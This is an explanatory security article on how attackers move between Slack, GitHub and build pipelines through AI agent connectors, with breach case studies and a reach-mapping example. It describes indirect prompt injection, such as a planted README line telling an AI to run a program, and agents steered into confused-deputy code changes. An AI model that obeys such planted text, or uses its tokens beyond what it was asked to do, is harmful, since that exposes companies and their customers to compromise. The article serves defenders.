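# How attackers move between Slack, GitHub and build pipelines through AI agent connectors

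## What are agent connectors, and what does it mean to move between systems through them?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling software tools, often without a person approving each step. Many companies now link agents to services their staff already use, such as Slack, a workplace chat program, and GitHub, a site where programmers store code and review changes to it. Each link, called a connector, lets the agent read from a service or act there. The agent gets this access through a token, a string that proves to the service that its holder has permission.

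Anyone who holds an ordinary token can use it, so a thief who copies one can do whatever the agent could do with it. An outsider may also be able to make the agent use the token for them, without stealing it, by getting the agent to read the right text. Either way, someone who starts with access to one system, perhaps only the ability to post in a chat channel, can end up changing things in another. Security specialists call this lateral movement. Connectors matter to it because the company has already allowed the actions involved.

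### How a connector gets its access

Many connectors follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Before MCP, developers had to write custom code for each new data source. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* describes how a developer can expose a service's data through an MCP server, to which any AI application built as an MCP client can connect. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of the protocol's development kits, a fourfold increase within the year, and more than 950 servers in Claude's directory.

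Slack's MCP server is a fair example of what one connector can do. According to Slack, it lets an agent search messages and files, read the complete history of a channel or thread, send messages, create channels and upload files. The scope of an agent's token, which lists the actions the token permits, limits what that agent may do. Slack has a separate scope entry for each kind of access. `chat:write` covers sending messages, `channels:history` covers reading public channels, and private channels and direct messages each need their own entry.

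The token itself comes out of a procedure named OAuth, which lets a user give an app access to a service without handing over a password. Slack's *Installing via OAuth authorization code flow* sets out three steps:

1. The app sends the user to a Slack page that shows the permissions the app wants.
2. The user approves, and Slack sends the user back to the app with a temporary code that expires after ten minutes.
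3. The app exchanges the code for a token. To do so it must also present its client secret, a password of its own, so the code alone is of no use to someone who intercepts it.

The token lets the app act under its own name or on behalf of the person who approved it, depending on what the app requested. Slack's MCP server uses the second kind of token, and workspace administrators can decide which apps may connect.

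From then on, the app sends its token with every request, and the user sees no further consent screen unless the app requests more access. The user has agreed to a list of actions, but the consent screen can't show which messages an agent will later read or what instructions they will contain.

### A bug report, from Slack to GitHub and back

Suppose a support worker, using their own Slack login, posts in a channel that the product's export button produces an empty file. No agent is involved until a developer replies in the thread, mentions @GitHub and asks for a fix. The mention starts a session of Copilot, GitHub's coding agent. GitHub (2026) opened this feature to business customers as a public preview in August 2026.

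The agent first reads the thread. GitHub's app for Slack does this under its own identity, using the Slack token it received when someone installed it. GitHub's *Integrating Copilot cloud agent with Slack* warns that the agent captures the entire thread as context, so the agent uses the support worker's message and everyone else's replies in its work.

To start a session that changes code, a developer must also have linked a GitHub account and have write access to the repository, which holds the project's code and its history. Linking the account requires another OAuth consent, which creates another token. The GitHub listing in Slack's *Browse Apps* shows that the app stores an encrypted Slack token and, for each user who has connected an account, an encrypted GitHub token, so one connector holds credentials for both systems.

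The agent now works in a sandbox, an isolated computer in the cloud. It writes the fix on a new branch, a separate copy of the code, and opens a pull request, a proposed change that others can review before anyone merges it. Because the request came from a channel, the pull request carries the Copilot app's identity. If the developer had sent a direct message, the agent would have used the permissions of the developer's personal GitHub account. GitHub limits the agent's own credential to simple pushes to a single branch, and the agent can't approve or merge its pull request.

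Anthropic made much the same choice for Claude Tag, its product for using Claude inside Slack. *Agent identity in Claude Tag* explains that when several people steer one agent in a channel, no single person's permissions would always be right. Claude therefore posts as the Claude app and opens pull requests as the Claude GitHub App, with access that an administrator sets.

The new pull request can start the build pipeline, the automation that tests, builds and releases code when a repository changes. Programmers often call this CI, short for continuous integration. In GitHub's version, GitHub Actions, a file in the repository defines a workflow made up of jobs, and GitHub runs each job on a runner, usually a fresh virtual machine. To test the fix, the runner has to execute the code the agent just wrote. It does so under yet another identity, using a token that GitHub creates for that job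 alone when the job starts. The token works only in the repository that contains the workflow and expires when the job finishes.

A pipeline may also have secrets, which are credentials the company has stored for it, such as a cloud key or a token for publishing software packages. GitHub therefore treats Copilot like an outside contributor to an open-source project. According to GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026), workflows on the agent's changes wait until a person approves the run, though since March 2026 a repository's administrators can turn this requirement off. In this case the developer looks over the change and approves the run, and the tests pass.

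Last, the agent reports back. GitHub's app uses its Slack token to post a summary and a link to the pull request. Claude Tag can also follow the tests. In examples from Anthropic's *Fix bugs*, the agent subscribes to a pull request and posts in Slack when the pipeline finishes. The same guide includes a standing instruction for Claude to try to reproduce every bug report that arrives in a channel and open a draft pull request whenever it succeeds. With that instruction in place, the support worker's message would have been enough to start the work, without a request from a developer.

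### Three forms of lateral movement

MITRE, an American non-profit that keeps a widely used catalogue of attackers' techniques, defines lateral movement as the techniques adversaries use to enter and control remote systems on a network. The first system an attacker enters is often not the one they want, so they explore the network and move to other systems.

| Form | What the attacker needs | Example | What defenders may notice |
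|---|---|---|---|
| Across a network | A path to the next machine, plus a software flaw or a working login there | A remote-desktop session from an infected laptop to a file server | Connections between machines that rarely connect |
| Replaying stolen credentials | A copy of a password hash, session cookie or token | An attacker copies a connector's token and uses it from another computer | A familiar token arriving from an unfamiliar address |
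| Along the organisation's own workflows | A way to put input into an automation | A chat message that an agent turns into a code change | The usual account doing its usual kind of work |

According to MITRE's catalogue, which already has a separate entry for stolen tokens, attackers use them in place of a login to bypass normal authentication. If a cloud service accepts the token from any address, the attacker can use it from outside the company's network.

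The Slack example makes workflow-based lateral movement possible. The company has allowed a message in a channel to lead to a pull request, and a pull request to lead to a job on a runner. An attacker who can supply input at the start of that sequence may be able to affect what happens at the end without opening any new connection.

Some of these techniques are older than AI agents. MITRE lists attackers who take over software deployment tools, which companies sometimes build into their pipelines, and attackers who plant malicious code in shared storage, such as an internal code repository, for a colleague to run. In *AI agents as attack pivots*, Schneider (2026) argues that agents widen the range of possible starting points. An agent takes instructions in ordinary language, so any text it reads could carry one, and a single agent may connect systems that had no direct link before. Schneider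 regards this as a new class of lateral movement, though one could object that it is only credential abuse under another name.

Attackers can also combine these forms. Someone with a stolen Slack token could post in a channel that an agent monitors, and the company's own automation would then act on the message.

### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

Prompt injection is text placed in material an agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, distinguishes direct injection, where the attacker addresses the model, from indirect injection, where the attacker plants the text in something the agent will later retrieve. One example is a coding assistant that can browse the web and run commands. A user asks it to find popular projects and set one up. An attacker has added a line to one project's README (the file that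 introduces the project) that tells any AI reading it to download and run a program. The assistant may do so, even though the user didn't ask for it.

This can happen because the model receives the user's request and the README as text in the same context, with no reliable marker of which is an instruction and which is information. Filtering the text and separating it from the instructions both help, but Dehghantanha judges neither reliable yet and advises operators to assume that the model may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it. Pipelines can have the same weakness. Microsoft (2026) describes AI code reviewers that put a pull request's title, description and comments, some of them written by strangers, into a prompt and treat the model's output as actionable.

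A confused deputy is a program that uses its own authority for someone who lacks it. A small change to the export bug example would make the agent one. Only people with write access can start or steer a Copilot session that changes code, but GitHub lets anyone in the Slack conversation provide input. Suppose a colleague without write access adds to the thread that the fix should also remove the login check on exports. The developer, in a hurry, asks the agent to do what the thread describes. The agent then writes the colleague's change into the repository's new branch, which the colleague could not have done alone.

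Nothing in that scenario requires hidden text or tricking the model. GitHub presents input from people without write access as a way to help guide the work, and usually it will be. A reviewer can also still reject the change. But when the work begins in Slack, the same agent can take input from a wider group of people than it can on GitHub's own site, where GitHub says comments from users without write access never reach the agent.

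Confused deputy problems can also occur without a language model. The security guidance for the Model Context Protocol uses the term for a server that connects many client programs to another service under one shared OAuth identity. If the server does not ask for consent separately for each client, an attacker's client can use a user's earlier approval to get access that the user never agreed to give it.

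### Why each step can look legitimate in the logs

A service's log records which account performed which action. In the version of the export bug where the colleague slipped in a request to remove the login check, Slack would record an approved app reading a thread and posting a reply. GitHub would record a commit (a saved set of changes) with Copilot as its author and the developer as co-author. GitHub signs these commits and marks them "Verified", which confirms that the agent made the commit and that nobody has altered it since. The mark doesn't show whose message in the thread led to the change. The pipeline would record a job that an authorised person approved, running with the token GitHub made for it.

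All of those entries are accurate, and a harmless run would leave the same ones. Schneider points out that conventional monitoring rules look for events such as failed logins and unusual network connections, and an agent using its own permissions causes neither. The two runs differ in the text the agent read and who wrote it, which a list of permitted actions does not record.

Some agents leave a trail between systems. GitHub's agent puts a link to its session log in each commit message, and pull requests from Claude Tag, according to Anthropic, link back to the Slack thread that started them. An investigator who already suspects a particular change can follow those links by hand. A badly built connector can make the trail unreliable if it accepts tokens meant for another service and passes them along, because the receiving service's logs may then attribute the requests to the wrong identity.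 The Model Context Protocol guidance forbids servers to do this, partly for that reason.

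## How does an attacker gain the use of an agent's access?

An attacker can use an agent's access by copying its token and sending requests with it from another computer, or by planting text that the agent will act on. The second method doesn't require the attacker to see the token.

The two routes call for different defences. A company that discovers a theft can revoke the token so that the service stops accepting it. It can also bind tokens to a particular machine or program in advance, so that a copy fails anywhere else. Binding doesn't stop a hijacked agent, because the real agent is presenting a valid token from its usual servers. Revoking the token stops a hijacked agent, but it also stops the agent's proper work, and the agent may read the same planted text again once someone reconnects it.

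### The Salesloft Drift breach

The 2025 breach at Salesloft, which sells software for sales teams, was a large-scale example of the first route. Salesloft's product Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites. Customers connect it to other services, including Salesforce, where many companies keep their customer records. Drift therefore held OAuth tokens for many companies' accounts.

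The attacker started with Salesloft's GitHub account, which they had access to from March to June 2025, according to Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*, where the company posted its updates. They downloaded material from several repositories, added a guest user and set up workflows. Mandiant, the Google-owned firm that Salesloft hired to investigate, later dated the start of the intrusion to 22 March. It found that the attacker had used Salesloft's personal access tokens, which let programs act on GitHub as a particular user, to explore the account and list its secrets. The attacker also took code and the secrets stored in environment variables, the settings a program reads when it runs.

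Next the attacker entered Drift's environment on Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud, and took the customers' OAuth tokens. Secrets copied from GitHub would be an obvious way in, but Salesloft has not confirmed that the attacker used them. CyberScoop noted at the time that Salesloft had also not explained how the attacker got into the GitHub account, and Mandiant's closing summary does not explain it.

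The attacker used the tokens to export large volumes of data from customers' Salesforce systems from 8 August until at least 18 August, according to Google's advisory on the breach, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025). They ran queries to count and retrieve records of accounts, sales opportunities, users and support cases. Then they searched the stolen data for AWS keys, passwords, and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. Google judged that the attacker mainly wanted credentials, so the customer records were partly a means of getting into more systems.

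Google's advisory gives no number of victims, but its threat team told The Hacker News (2025) in August that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. By September, 22 companies had confirmed an impact (The Hacker News, 2025). The real number is probably between the two, because the first figure includes organisations that may have lost nothing and the second leaves out any affected company that had not disclosed it.

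Drift's chat agent was valuable to the attacker because it kept so many customers' tokens in one place. The attacker did not have to trick the agent, and in both companies' accounts the language model plays no part in the attack.

### What revocation fixed, and what it left

On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access tokens and its refresh tokens, which an app uses to get new access tokens without asking the user again. That ended the attacker's use of those tokens in Salesforce. Salesloft at first said that customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce were unaffected, but on 28 August Google's investigators confirmed that the attacker had also stolen tokens for Drift's email integration. The attacker had used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google revoked those tokens and advised every Drift customer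 to treat any token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised.

Some customers had connected Drift to other services with API keys they managed themselves. Salesloft could invalidate the OAuth tokens centrally but had to ask these customers to revoke their keys in each service. Salesloft took Drift offline on 5 September and brought it back on 16 September, with some integrations still to be restored. Mandiant finished its work on 30 September. The changes to Salesloft's GitHub account included removing personal access tokens and outside collaborators as means of access.

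None of this could cancel an AWS key or a password that the attacker had found in a customer's support cases. Each customer had to search its own records for credentials and replace them, which takes much longer than revoking one app's tokens.

The theft left signs that a customer could look for. Drift's genuine traffic came from a known set of IP addresses, and Clari/Salesloft told partners to treat any successful connection that used a Drift token from another address as suspect. Most of the attacker's addresses on Google's list were exit points of Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. The attacker deleted some query jobs in Salesforce, but the logs remained.

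### Secrets in public code

An attacker can sometimes get credentials without breaking in, because developers leave them in public code. Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (November 2026) describes attackers who used ARTEX, a framework of AI agents for offensive security work, to search GitHub for the client secrets that OAuth apps present when they request a token.

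Such a secret can be more useful to an attacker than a token, because it may let them obtain new tokens. Salesloft could revoke the tokens that the Drift attacker held, but the owner of an exposed app secret has to replace the secret as well as revoke the tokens already in use. Deleting the secret from the public code does not help if someone has already copied it.

According to Microsoft, agents working for the attackers then used the compromised applications to take further actions inside the affected organisations. *Hackers enlist Artex to scan GitHub repositories for exposed secrets* (Jones, 2026) reports that, from 28 October, Microsoft's researchers saw sign-ins to several organisations' cloud environments from a single internet address, made with application credentials that were still valid. In one case the attackers stole credentials and took data from Azure Key Vaults, where Microsoft's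 cloud customers store secrets, and from storage accounts. They also abused the victim's Azure AI services and tried to steal authentication tokens from App Service, which hosts web applications. The security company Todyl had described a campaign from the same address a day before Microsoft's report.

The AI agents in this case belonged to the attackers, and the applications they took over may have had nothing to do with AI. But a connector that uses OAuth is also an application, often with its own secret, and its developers can expose it in the same way. A company that finds one of its secrets in a public repository should assume someone else has found it too.

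### An AI tool at Vercel

Vercel, which hosts websites and web applications, disclosed a breach in April 2026. Vercel (2026) traces it to Context.ai, a small AI tool that a Vercel employee used. After compromising the tool, the attacker took over the employee's Google Workspace account at Vercel and used it to take over their Vercel account. From there the attacker reached an internal environment and decrypted customers' environment variables.

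Context AI's *Security Incident Response Statement* (2026) says the incident involved users of its consumer product, a workspace where people work with AI agents on presentations, documents and spreadsheets, but not its installations for business customers. If the Vercel employee used the consumer version, as seems likely, a tool that one person had signed up for gave an outsider a way into Vercel.

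The attacker probably abused an OAuth grant, the access a user gives an app on a consent screen. Vercel reports a broader compromise of the tool's Google Workspace OAuth app, potentially affecting hundreds of users across many organisations, and published the app's identifier so that administrators could check for it. Vercel doesn't explain how the attacker got from the app to control of the employee's whole account. Either the token's scope was very broad or the attacker found something else that helped them take over the account.

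The attacker read variables that Vercel calls "non-sensitive", which means only that customers had not marked them as sensitive. That setting protects a variable's value from being read later. Vercel warned that the unmarked variables might still include API keys, database credentials and signing keys, and asked affected customers to replace them. Deleting a Vercel project would not be enough, because a copied key may still work on the system it was made for.

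With help from GitHub, Microsoft and two other organisations, Vercel confirmed that nobody had tampered with the software packages it publishes. It closed the incident on 16 October, almost six months after its first bulletin.

### Planted text and the promptware kill chain

An attacker who takes the second route has to get text in front of the agent and rely on the model to act on it. Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Promptware Kill Chain* that these attacks have come to resemble malware. They call text, images or audio that make an application's language model carry out malicious actions "promptware". In security, a kill chain is the sequence of steps in an attack, and theirs has seven.

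| Stage | What happens | When an attacker can do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | The planted text enters the model's context | Never |
| Privilege escalation | The text gets the model to do something its training or instructions forbid, often called jailbreaking | When the agent would carry out the request anyway |
| Reconnaissance | The text makes the model look for files, tools and other agents within its reach | When the attacker has prepared for a particular application |
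| Persistence | The instruction outlasts the session, in material the agent will retrieve again or in its long-term memory | When one session is enough |
| Command and control | The agent keeps fetching new instructions from the internet | In most attacks; this stage also requires persistence |
| Lateral movement | The attack reaches another agent, user, application or system | When the first agent can already reach the target |
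| Actions on objective | The attacker gets a result, such as stolen data, a payment or code running on a machine | Never, if the attack is to succeed |

In an ordinary intrusion, attackers study the target before they enter, but in this sequence reconnaissance happens after entry, when the planted text prompts the model to work out what it can reach. An attacker could therefore put text on a web page without knowing which application will read it.

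The second row matters a good deal for connectors. Coding agents are often meant to read files and open pull requests, so an attacker who asks for these actions may have no safety training to overcome. Making agents better at refusing obviously harmful requests would not stop an attack made up of ordinary ones.

Brodt and colleagues define lateral movement broadly enough to include movement between agents inside one application, as when text that one agent has read causes another to act. Their definition also covers an assistant using its permissions to operate other applications on the same device. In one demonstration, a calendar invitation led Google Assistant to control devices in a home.

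Two further kinds move from one device or user to another. Morris II, a worm that researchers demonstrated in March 2024, is an example of the first. It made email assistants copy the planted text into outgoing messages, where other people's assistants would read it. In the second kind, one application writes poisoned data to a shared place, and another application's model later reads it. Shared repositories and pipelines make this possible. This kind is the closest to the movement from Slack to GitHub in the export-bug example.

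### How often planted text has crossed systems

The paper reviews 36 incidents and studies from February 2023 to January 2026, and its table marks lateral movement in 11 of them. These are none of the three cases from 2023, three of the 12 from 2024 and eight of the 21 since then. According to the abstract, at least 21 attacks had four or more stages. The introduction gives 15, but the table supports the higher figure.

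These numbers are better evidence of which attacks are possible than of how often they happen. The researchers chose prominent cases, and many of those were demonstrations rather than attacks on real victims. Some of the increase may reflect what security researchers chose to try once agents had more tools.

Some of the classifications are also debatable. In a case called CurXecute, a message in Slack or GitHub led Cursor, an AI coding tool, to run an attacker's code. The table marks no lateral movement there, although most companies would surely say that an attack that went from a chat message to a programmer's machine had crossed a boundary. For defenders interested in movement through workflows, the count of 11 is probably too low.

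### A valid token from the expected place

The checks that could expose the Drift theft are of little use here, as another case in the table shows. Text in a GitHub issue led Comet, an AI browser made by Perplexity, to take data from a user's Gmail account and send phishing messages. Comet is the user's own browser, so its requests to Gmail would presumably have come from the user's login and computer. A check against known addresses would not have raised an alarm, and a token bound to that computer would have worked as usual.

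The first job after such an attack is to find the attacker's instruction. Brodt and colleagues distinguish two kinds of persistence, depending on where the instruction is stored. If it is in a document or an email, the agent will read it again only when it retrieves that item, and deleting the item removes the problem. If the agent has saved the instruction in its long-term memory, it can affect every later session, and somebody has to clear the memory as well. Issuing new credentials would not remove the instruction in either case.

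An attack can also switch routes partway through. In the AgentFlayer demonstration, text in a ticket on Jira, a service for tracking work, caused Cursor to leak credentials. An attacker could then have copied the credentials and used them elsewhere, so the defender would have had to revoke them as well as remove the ticket.

### Is this a third class of lateral movement?

Schneider argues that agents have added a third class of lateral movement to the two that defenders already know, across networks and with stolen identities. In this third class, which he calls agent-mediated, the attacker changes what the agent decides to do with the access it already has. He rejects the objection that this is only credential abuse, because the attacker never acquires a token and replays it the way a credential thief does.

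That answer seems correct but incomplete. Drift and Comet required different evidence to detect and different work to clean up, so a defender who treated them as the same problem would handle one of them badly.

But Schneider also describes the agent's role as a confused-deputy attack, a problem decades older than language models. The textbook example is a compiler, which turns source code into a runnable program. The compiler has permission to write to a billing file that its users can't write to. When a user names that file as the place to put the compiler's output, the compiler overwrites it. The two familiar remedies are to have the program act with the permissions of whoever made the request, or to have its owner restrict what it can do. If these work for agents, a third class seems unnecessary.

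The first remedy works in some cases. GitHub's agent already applies it in direct messages, so someone who can't change the code can't get the agent to change it for them. Planted text is harder to stop. In the earlier README example, the user was allowed to ask for the project to be set up, so an agent that borrowed the user's permissions would pass the check and might still follow the planted instruction.

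The compiler can at least identify which part of its input is the file name and who supplied it, but a language model can't reliably separate the request from the README, so there is no dependable way to tell whose instructions a given action follows. This is the best argument for treating agents as a special case.

The second remedy doesn't depend on knowing whose instruction the agent followed, and it includes most of Schneider's advice. He recommends that no agent should both read from a source that outsiders can write to and act on a privileged system. Where that isn't possible, he would track which data came from untrusted sources and require approval before it triggers a privileged action. Security engineers were limiting permissions and tracking untrusted data long before agents existed, but these measures may hold up more work now. Once a model has read a stranger's message, anything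 it writes afterwards could reflect that message, so a strict rule would require a person to approve a lot of harmless work.

Schneider also notes that six organisations and research groups have independently described the same pattern. They seem to agree that agents can carry attacks between systems, but this doesn't establish a new class. One of his examples, a list of risks from the software security group OWASP, puts part of the problem under identity and privilege abuse. Brodt and colleagues name the abuse of trust relationships between systems as a traditional means of lateral movement, alongside network exploitation and credential theft, so on their account a third kind already existed before agents.

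Schneider's incidents leave some doubt as well. The one confirmed attack among his main examples involved Cline, an AI coding assistant. A researcher had shown that an attacker could use a planted issue title to steal a publishing token through an agent in Cline's build pipeline. Eight days after the researcher made this public, somebody used a stolen token to publish an altered version of Cline. Schneider thinks the attacker very likely followed the demonstrated steps, but he acknowledges that the public advisory does not establish this. Even if they did, the attack ended with someone using a stolen credential, which puts it in his second class. His other two main cases, from the company Orca Security, were staged. In one, an agent for a cloud security scanner took instructions from the labels on a virtual machine, and in the other, a customer service agent took them from a comment on an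 order.

The confused-deputy reply is therefore the better explanation of the mechanism, although one of its two standard remedies is much weaker when the deputy is a language model. Schneider's term is still useful to incident responders, because if they record a hijacked agent as credential abuse, they are likely to spend the first hours replacing tokens that nobody stole.

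## How far can one agent's tokens reach?

An attacker who copies an agent's token or steers the agent with planted text starts with the access the agent already has. The harm they can do depends on what the tokens permit and what those permitted actions trigger in other systems. The permissions are fairly easy to check because the consent screen lists them, but finding the effects in other systems takes more work.

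### What each kind of token permits

An agent that works across chat, code and builds can depend on several kinds of credential, either directly or through the pipelines it starts. The table compares seven, drawing mainly on Slack's *Tokens* and GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens*. In the first two rows, "rotation" means that tokens expire and the app must fetch new ones.

| Credential | What it permits | How long it lasts | Whose authority it carries |
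|---|---|---|---|
| Slack bot token | The bot scopes the app requested | Rotation is optional | The app's |
| Slack user token | The user scopes the app requested, within what one person can see and do | Rotation is optional; the token fails if the company deactivates the person's account | That person's |
| GitHub personal access token (classic) | Its scopes, in every repository its creator can reach | Expiry is optional; GitHub removes tokens that go unused for a year | The creator's |
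| GitHub personal access token (fine-grained) | Chosen permissions, in some or all repositories of one user or organisation | The creator picks a date or no expiry, unless the organisation sets a maximum | The creator's |
| GitHub App installation token | The app's permissions, in every repository the installation covers, unless the app asks for less | One hour | The app's |
| `GITHUB_TOKEN` | The job's permissions, in the workflow's own repository | Until the job ends, and at most six hours on GitHub's runners | That of the GitHub Actions app |
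| Cloud credential obtained with a pipeline's identity | Whatever the company's cloud settings allow that pipeline | One job | That of a role in the cloud account |

A Slack bot token and a user token can carry the same scope and still give very different access. *Bot and user tokens explained* (Ussery, 2026) gives the example of `chat:write`, which lets an app post as itself with a bot token and as a particular person with a user token. A user token can also let an app read conversations that the person can see but the bot hasn't been invited to. An agent running on a finance director's token could probably read far more than one running on a new employee's, even though both consent screens would list the same scopes.

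Ussery, an engineer at Slack, recommends bot tokens for most features, partly because they keep working no matter who installed the app. As a result, closing a departing employee's account won't remove the agents they set up.

On GitHub, a classic personal token gives access to every repository its creator can reach, including those in the organisations they belong to. GitHub recommends fine-grained tokens instead, and an organisation can require approval for each one. But fine-grained tokens can't yet work across several organisations at once or access Packages, GitHub's package hosting service, among other limits. A team whose agent needs either of these has a reason to keep a classic token, which also gives the agent access to all the other repositories its creator can reach.

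GitHub advises companies to use a GitHub App for any long-lived integration. The app proves its identity with a signed message and receives an installation token. It can request a token limited to certain repositories and permissions; otherwise, the token covers every repository and permission granted to the installation. The token expires after an hour, and GitHub's development kits then fetch another automatically. A thief who has only a copied token can therefore use it for an hour at most, but an attacker who is directing the agent's actions can continue for longer because the agent's software renews the token.

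Pipelines can use a cloud service without storing a key for it. Under the OpenID Connect standard, a job asks GitHub for a signed statement of where it is running. The cloud provider checks the statement against conditions the company has set and, if it meets them, issues an access token. According to GitHub's *OpenID Connect*, that token works for a single job, so the pipeline's secrets contain no long-lived cloud key for an attacker to copy.

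The company sets the conditions a pipeline must meet to qualify. According to GitHub, by default the statement's "subject" combines details such as the organisation, repository and branch, while its "audience" names only the repository's owner. Companies typically check both. If a company checks the audience alone, a job in any of its repositories could get the same cloud access.

### Why a scope understates reach

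According to Slack's *Scopes*, an app has no access by default, so its scopes limit the requests it can make to Slack. A token can also have less access than its scopes suggest. On GitHub, a token with the `admin:org` scope gives administrative access to an organisation only if one of the organisation's owners created it.

A token's scope lists the actions it allows in one service, but not the access to other services that those actions can lead to. The Drift attacker looked for AWS keys in Salesforce records, yet an administrator who approved Drift's access to Salesforce would have seen no mention of AWS on the consent screen.

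Write permission has the same problem. An agent with `chat:write` may be able to post in a channel where a second agent turns bug reports into pull requests. Whoever approved the scope may not know about the second agent. If someone connected it after the approval, the first agent's reach grew without any change to its token.

What a token can access may also depend on who starts the workflow. Slack's workflow tokens last at most 15 minutes, but they come with a feature Slack calls "borrowed visibility", which can let a workflow see a private channel its bot never joined. The person who started the workflow must be a member of that channel, and must either have started the workflow there or have picked the channel in its form. The workflow can't act as that person, but an administrator who checked only the bot's channel memberships would miss this access.

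### Mapping an invented company

One way to include these effects is to draw each system as a point, with an arrow from one point to another when access to the first yields a credential for the second or causes an action there. Reach is everything someone can get to by following the arrows, whereas a list of scopes covers only the arrows that leave the agent. An analyst can find the reach by marking the starting point and every point its arrows lead to, then following the arrows out of those points until a round adds nothing new.

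Fernhill, an invented company, publishes a software package that its customers install. Its agent reads Slack and the public issues where anyone can report a problem. The agent may merge changes to the documentation repository but may only propose changes to the product repository. Each repository has a pipeline, and both pipelines can use the token needed to publish the package, perhaps because an administrator once stored it for the whole organisation.

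| From | To | Why there is an arrow |
|---|---|---|
| Public issues | Agent | The agent acts on text that anyone can write |
| Slack | Agent | The agent acts on text that anyone in the workspace can write |
| Agent | Documentation repository | The agent may merge changes |
| Agent | Product repository | The agent may propose changes, which a person may then merge |
| Documentation repository | Documentation pipeline | A merge starts a job |
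| Product repository | Product pipeline | A merge starts a job |
| Either pipeline | Publishing token | Its jobs can use the token |
| Publishing token | Published package | Its holder can release a new version |
| Published package | Customers' computers | Customers install new versions |

The agent has permission to read two sources of text, change the documentation and suggest changes to the product, but not to publish anything. A stranger who can open an issue can still reach customers' computers through the pipelines, because each pipeline holds a credential that the agent lacks.

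One of the two routes avoids the product repository. A malicious change to the documentation could start a job that uses the publishing token to release an altered package. The product's source code would not change, so its history would contain no trace of the attack.

If the agent's tokens expired after an hour, a stolen copy would be less useful, but every arrow on this map would remain.

By default, GitHub does not start another workflow when a job pushes code using its `GITHUB_TOKEN`. This rule exists to prevent accidental loops, but it also removes an easy way for an attacker to get from one workflow to the next. Two events, `workflow_dispatch` and `repository_dispatch`, are exceptions and always start a run. The rule also applies only to that token, so a change that the agent merges with its own app's token can still start a pipeline.

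### How much does review help?

Arrows show what is possible, but some are much harder for an attacker to follow than others. Suppose review stops 20% of bad changes to Fernhill's documentation and 90% of bad changes to its product. The 20% might represent an automated check the agent must pass before merging. Also suppose everything else goes the attacker's way, so the agent always obeys the planted text and the pipeline always publishes the package. These numbers are invented, but the pattern they produce doesn't depend much on the exact values.

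If review stops a share *f* of bad changes, at least one of *n* independent attempts succeeds with probability 1 − *f*ⁿ. With *f* at 0.2 for the documentation and 0.9 for the product, a single attempt succeeds with probability 0.8 through the documentation and 0.1 through the product. With five attempts, the probability rises to about 0.9997 (1 − 0.2⁵) through the documentation and about 0.41 (1 − 0.9⁵) through the product.

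An attacker can choose the easier route, so Fernhill's careful review of its product does little to protect the package. The attacker would need 16 independent attempts through the product to have a better chance of success than with one attempt through the documentation. Improving the product review to stop 99% of bad changes would not make the documentation route any harder. Removing the publishing token from the documentation pipeline would close that route and leave only the product route, where an attack is much less likely to succeed.

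Assuming that everything else succeeds overstates the chances of success for both routes. If the agent obeyed the planted text only half the time, the chances for one attempt would fall to 0.4 through the documentation and 0.05 through the other route. The documentation route would still be eight times as likely to succeed.

The assumption of independence is harder to defend, because it means that a reviewer who has just caught a malicious change looks at the next one as if nothing had happened. A reviewer would probably read later changes more closely and ask where the first one came from, and the company might switch the agent off. But a reviewer may also mistake a malicious change for careless work, reject it and think no more about it.

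Suppose, then, that some rejections raise an alarm, and that an alarm puts an end to all further attempts.

| Route | One attempt | Five independent attempts | Five, if half of rejections raise an alarm | Five, if every rejection raises an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation | 0.8 | 0.9997 | 0.89 | 0.8 |
| Product | 0.1 | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.1 |

Alarms make a large difference to the product route, where the attacker expects to fail several times before succeeding. They make much less difference to the documentation route, because the first attempt usually works and there is no rejection to learn from.

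Attempts can also depend on each other even without an alert reviewer. An automated check that rejects a change once will probably reject the same change every time, so five copies of one attack may be little more likely to succeed than one. An attacker who learns from each rejection could do better than the formula predicts. The figures for five independent attempts are therefore best treated as a warning about repeated attempts, and the single-attempt figures are a safer basis for comparing the two routes.

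### Cathedral and Anthropic

Fernhill's map has only a few points. A real company's map would also include its sales, HR and IT software, which may connect to chat and internal records. In October 2026, the security start-up Cathedral reported that it had entered Anthropic's internal systems through this kind of software.

*AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) describes Cathedral's access to Anthropic's systems as a test under the company's vulnerability disclosure programme, which lets outside researchers probe its systems and report what they find. Former staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency had founded Cathedral a few months earlier. According to Cathedral's draft report, which The Washington Post reviewed, its AI agents needed less than 12 hours to find ways in through flaws in third-party business software. They reached meeting transcripts,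 details of salaries and job offers, and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models.

Anthropic confirmed that the researchers had entered a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems. It said they had not reached its source code, its model weights (the trained numbers that make up a model) or customers' conversations with Claude. It also said that Cathedral had first spent days failing to break into Anthropic's own software. If so, the 12 hours cover only the successful part of the search, as Le Monde Informatique's *Des agents IA accèdent à des données internes d'Anthropic* points out.

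The two companies also disagree about how Cathedral behaved and how much the findings matter. The fullest account is in 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese report based on the Post's article. Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the national security implications, breaking some of the programme's rules and not disclosing everything it had done inside the systems. Cathedral replied that it had kept its access to data to the absolute minimum, in line with good research practice. Anthropic acknowledged that the systems held some business contact details for customers and partners, and basic user account records.

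Anthropic's monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and Anthropic cut off the access the same day, according to a spokesperson quoted in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026). The company found no evidence that anyone else had exploited the flaws. It disabled the affected software until the suppliers confirmed that they had fixed it.

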